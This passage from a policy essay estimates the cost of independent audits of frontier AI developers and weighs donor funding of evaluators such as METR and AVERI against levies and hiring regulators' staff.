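| Cost of one staff-year | $464,000 | $800,000 |
| Computing power for each developer | $250,000 | $2 million |
| Cost for each developer | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| Total per year | $5.9 million | $120 million |

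The five developers in the low case are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The high case adds Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and four others, perhaps from China or Europe. All of them would have to meet the law's computing threshold and revenue test, and the law would have to apply to the foreign ones.

The low case assumes six people working for four months, as in Apollo's assignment at OpenAI. Its cost per staff-year is AVERI's target budget divided by 28. The high case allows $800,000 for better pay and secure offices, because a think tank probably spends less on security than an auditor does.

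Computing costs are the hardest to predict. A compliance auditor who mainly reads logs needs little computing, while one who runs agents through thousands of long tasks could need a great deal. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing that the research group received in July 2026.

The low figure is close to Brundage and colleagues' rough price of $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and the high figure is above their range for AAL-3. Audit depth affects the total more than the number of developers does. Auditing all 12 developers at the low case's depth would cost $14 million a year, while auditing only five at the high case's depth would cost $50 million.

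In the low case, two teams of six could audit the five developers in turn. The high case would require 120 auditors working at once, more than METR and Apollo employ in total, even counting managers and office staff. Not all of the auditors would have to be AI researchers. Brundage told Kahn that he would combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity testing firms, safety non-profits and universities. If a third of the auditors had to be AI specialists, the high case would require 40 specialists.

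The estimate leaves out adequacy reviews, auditor training and checks on the auditors. If a public body repeated a fifth of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, the high case could rise to about $144 million.

METR's $71 million would pay for audits for 12 years in the low case or about seven months in the high case. Large developers could afford an audit in either case. In the high case, an audit would cost 0.05% of OpenAI's $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025. A developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would find it harder to afford, since the same audit would cost 2% of its revenue. A levy of 0.02% on combined revenue of $50 billion would cover the low case, while the high case would need 0.24%.

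Outside money could support auditors before they have their first client, fund things that no client wants to buy, and give developers less control over their auditors. These are better reasons to seek it than concern about whether developers can pay.

### The case for outside money

A donor can pay an evaluator whether or not the client likes the report. The Gujarat experiment supports separating auditors' pay from the client's approval, though it tested this together with other changes. Donations don't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with the developer. METR's researchers felt that pressure during the Hugging Face investigation even though, according to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI for it.

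Outside money can also pay for tools that many auditors share. Suppose a program for checking test logs costs $3 million to build and saves $500,000 on each audit. No single developer would pay for it, but across 12 audits it would save $6 million in the first year. Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. More than 25 organizations, including METR, Apollo and Anthropic, have used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce gave this figure in a fundraising appeal, when only about a fifth of its funding was earned revenue.

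A developer has even less reason to pay for a study of its competitors. According to METR's *Why donate?*, donors supported METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

Security is another shared cost. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. If attackers did steal sensitive information from an evaluator, a developer could cite the theft as a reason to shut out every evaluator.

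Auditors could avoid some of this expense by using the developer's computers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage raises the possibility of giving auditors company laptops so that they benefit from the developer's security. METR's team at Anthropic already has such laptops. But a company may be able to see what people do on its machines, which could deter employees from messaging the auditor privately. An auditor with its own secure systems could at least offer staff another way to make contact.

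The argument about training depends on when the costs fall. If each of the 120 auditors in the high case needed six months' training, their pay and other costs would total $48 million before any of them had completed an audit. A donor could cover that sum, which an audit firm might not risk while Congress could still override the Illinois law.

Money alone may not produce the auditors, though. Barnes once wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay was "skyrocketing". METR has since raised far more, but she still says it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. No officer or key employee listed in METR's 2024 filing received more than $275,000 that year, including pay from related organizations. Higher salaries might attract people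 from developers, but evaluators could also bid against each other for the same few researchers. Funders who want more auditors should therefore pay to train people from neighbouring fields, such as accounting and cybersecurity.

In theory, an evaluator with secure funding can also refuse bad terms, but there is little evidence that this happens. METR had donor money when it agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from its review of the pace of AI development. It obtained much better terms for its embedded team in October, after it raised the $71 million. But Anthropic had also made a public promise in between, and that promise seems at least as likely to explain the better terms. An evaluator would provide better evidence if it published the terms it had turned down.

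### Objections to relying on donors

Even a well-funded evaluator can't get access without a law or the developer's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

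Donors could pay for more staff and a separate office. They can't give METR the authority to audit developers, and the Illinois law will do so only partly, because a developer will have to admit an auditor but can choose which one. Until the law takes effect, donors can still fund tools and training, neither of which requires a developer's permission.

Donors may also own stakes in the companies they pay people to scrutinize. Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz both took part in the 2021 Anthropic investment round that Jaan Tallinn led. Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR and FAR.AI. Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supports AVERI, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. Neither investment shows that a donor has influenced a finding, but readers of an audit should know about such interests.

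Evaluators have different rules on donations from developers' employees. METR now bans them, though Barnes described an earlier policy of accepting some from staff who were not senior decision-makers. AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees below executive level. Some of these donors may want stricter audits because of what they have seen at work, but those who own shares could lose money if an audit delayed a release. AVERI reports that no donor provides a majority of its funding, which limits the influence of any one donor. It would help if evaluators also published donors' known holdings in the companies being assessed.

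An evaluator can lose its funding if a donor changes its mind or runs out of money. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated, decided to return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation after FTX collapsed. METR had net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Larger reserves and multi-year grants would reduce this risk, but evaluators would still be vulnerable to a change of strategy at Coefficient Giving, because it supports so many of them.

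Government funding is not necessarily more secure than donations. DSIT describes its funding figures for AISI as a guide and can move money between programmes. But a legislature can protect audit income from both donors' changing priorities and yearly budget negotiations by funding audits through a compulsory levy.

Philanthropy could let governments postpone paying for the work themselves, as some critics worry, especially if officials see donors covering the cost every year. The British government, however, increased AISI's funding in the same year that METR raised record commitments, and AISI itself supports METR. This is evidence against the worry, but it comes from only one country. Donors could reduce the risk by announcing when they will stop funding routine audits and, after that, supporting only research and pilots.

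Funders could also do harm by paying for weak checks that look thorough. AISI has written that the science is too immature for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe, although it considers them useful for checking companies' claims. A well-designed, donor-funded report might still lead customers to think a model has been certified as safe. Funders could insist that auditors state the limits of their reports. Brundage and colleagues also recommend funding independent analysis of the quality of audits and publishing the results. A grant for such analysis might do more good than a grant for another audit, because it would help readers judge audits in general.

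### Where the next dollar should go

A funder could instead pay people to track what developers disclose, or a legislature could fund more staff for regulators. The table compares what $1 million would buy, using AVERI's cost per staff-year for the first two rows and an assumed $200,000 to $250,000 for a public investigator.

| Use of $1 million | What it buys | Whose permission it needs | What limits it |
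|---|---|---|---|
| Audit capacity | About two staff-years of training, tool-building or audit work | The developer's, for an audit, unless a law requires access | A shortage of qualified people |
| Tracking disclosures | Two analysts for a year | Nobody's | Companies decide much of what they publish |
| Regulators' staff | Four or five investigators for a year | The legislature's | Low fines and narrow legal duties |

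The first million or two dollars would be best spent on tracking developers. Two or three analysts could probably read every framework, system card and revision from a dozen developers, compare them with earlier versions, and report possible violations. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex took only days. More technical tracking costs more. Epoch AI received $2.74 million for its public tracker of data centres, which could help outsiders notice computing power that a company hasn't accounted for publicly.

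The benefit soon falls, however, because a fourth analyst would mostly reread the same documents, and no number of analysts could check a test log that the company keeps private. After the first few million dollars, a private donor would probably do more good by funding shared audit tools, security and training. The training would have to start before 2028 for auditors to be ready for the first Illinois audits.

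A legislature should hire investigators first. Government investigators can demand records that a donor-funded group can only request, and a finding is of limited use if no official understands it well enough to act. New York City's weak enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools shows the value of competent staff. Private donors can help with training, but paying regulators' salaries would give them influence over the people who enforce the law.

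If Congress or a state required deep audits and assigned the auditors, a few investigators could not do the work alone, and developers should pay for it through a levy. Until such a law exists, a donor who funds a full audit is covering a cost the developer could easily afford.
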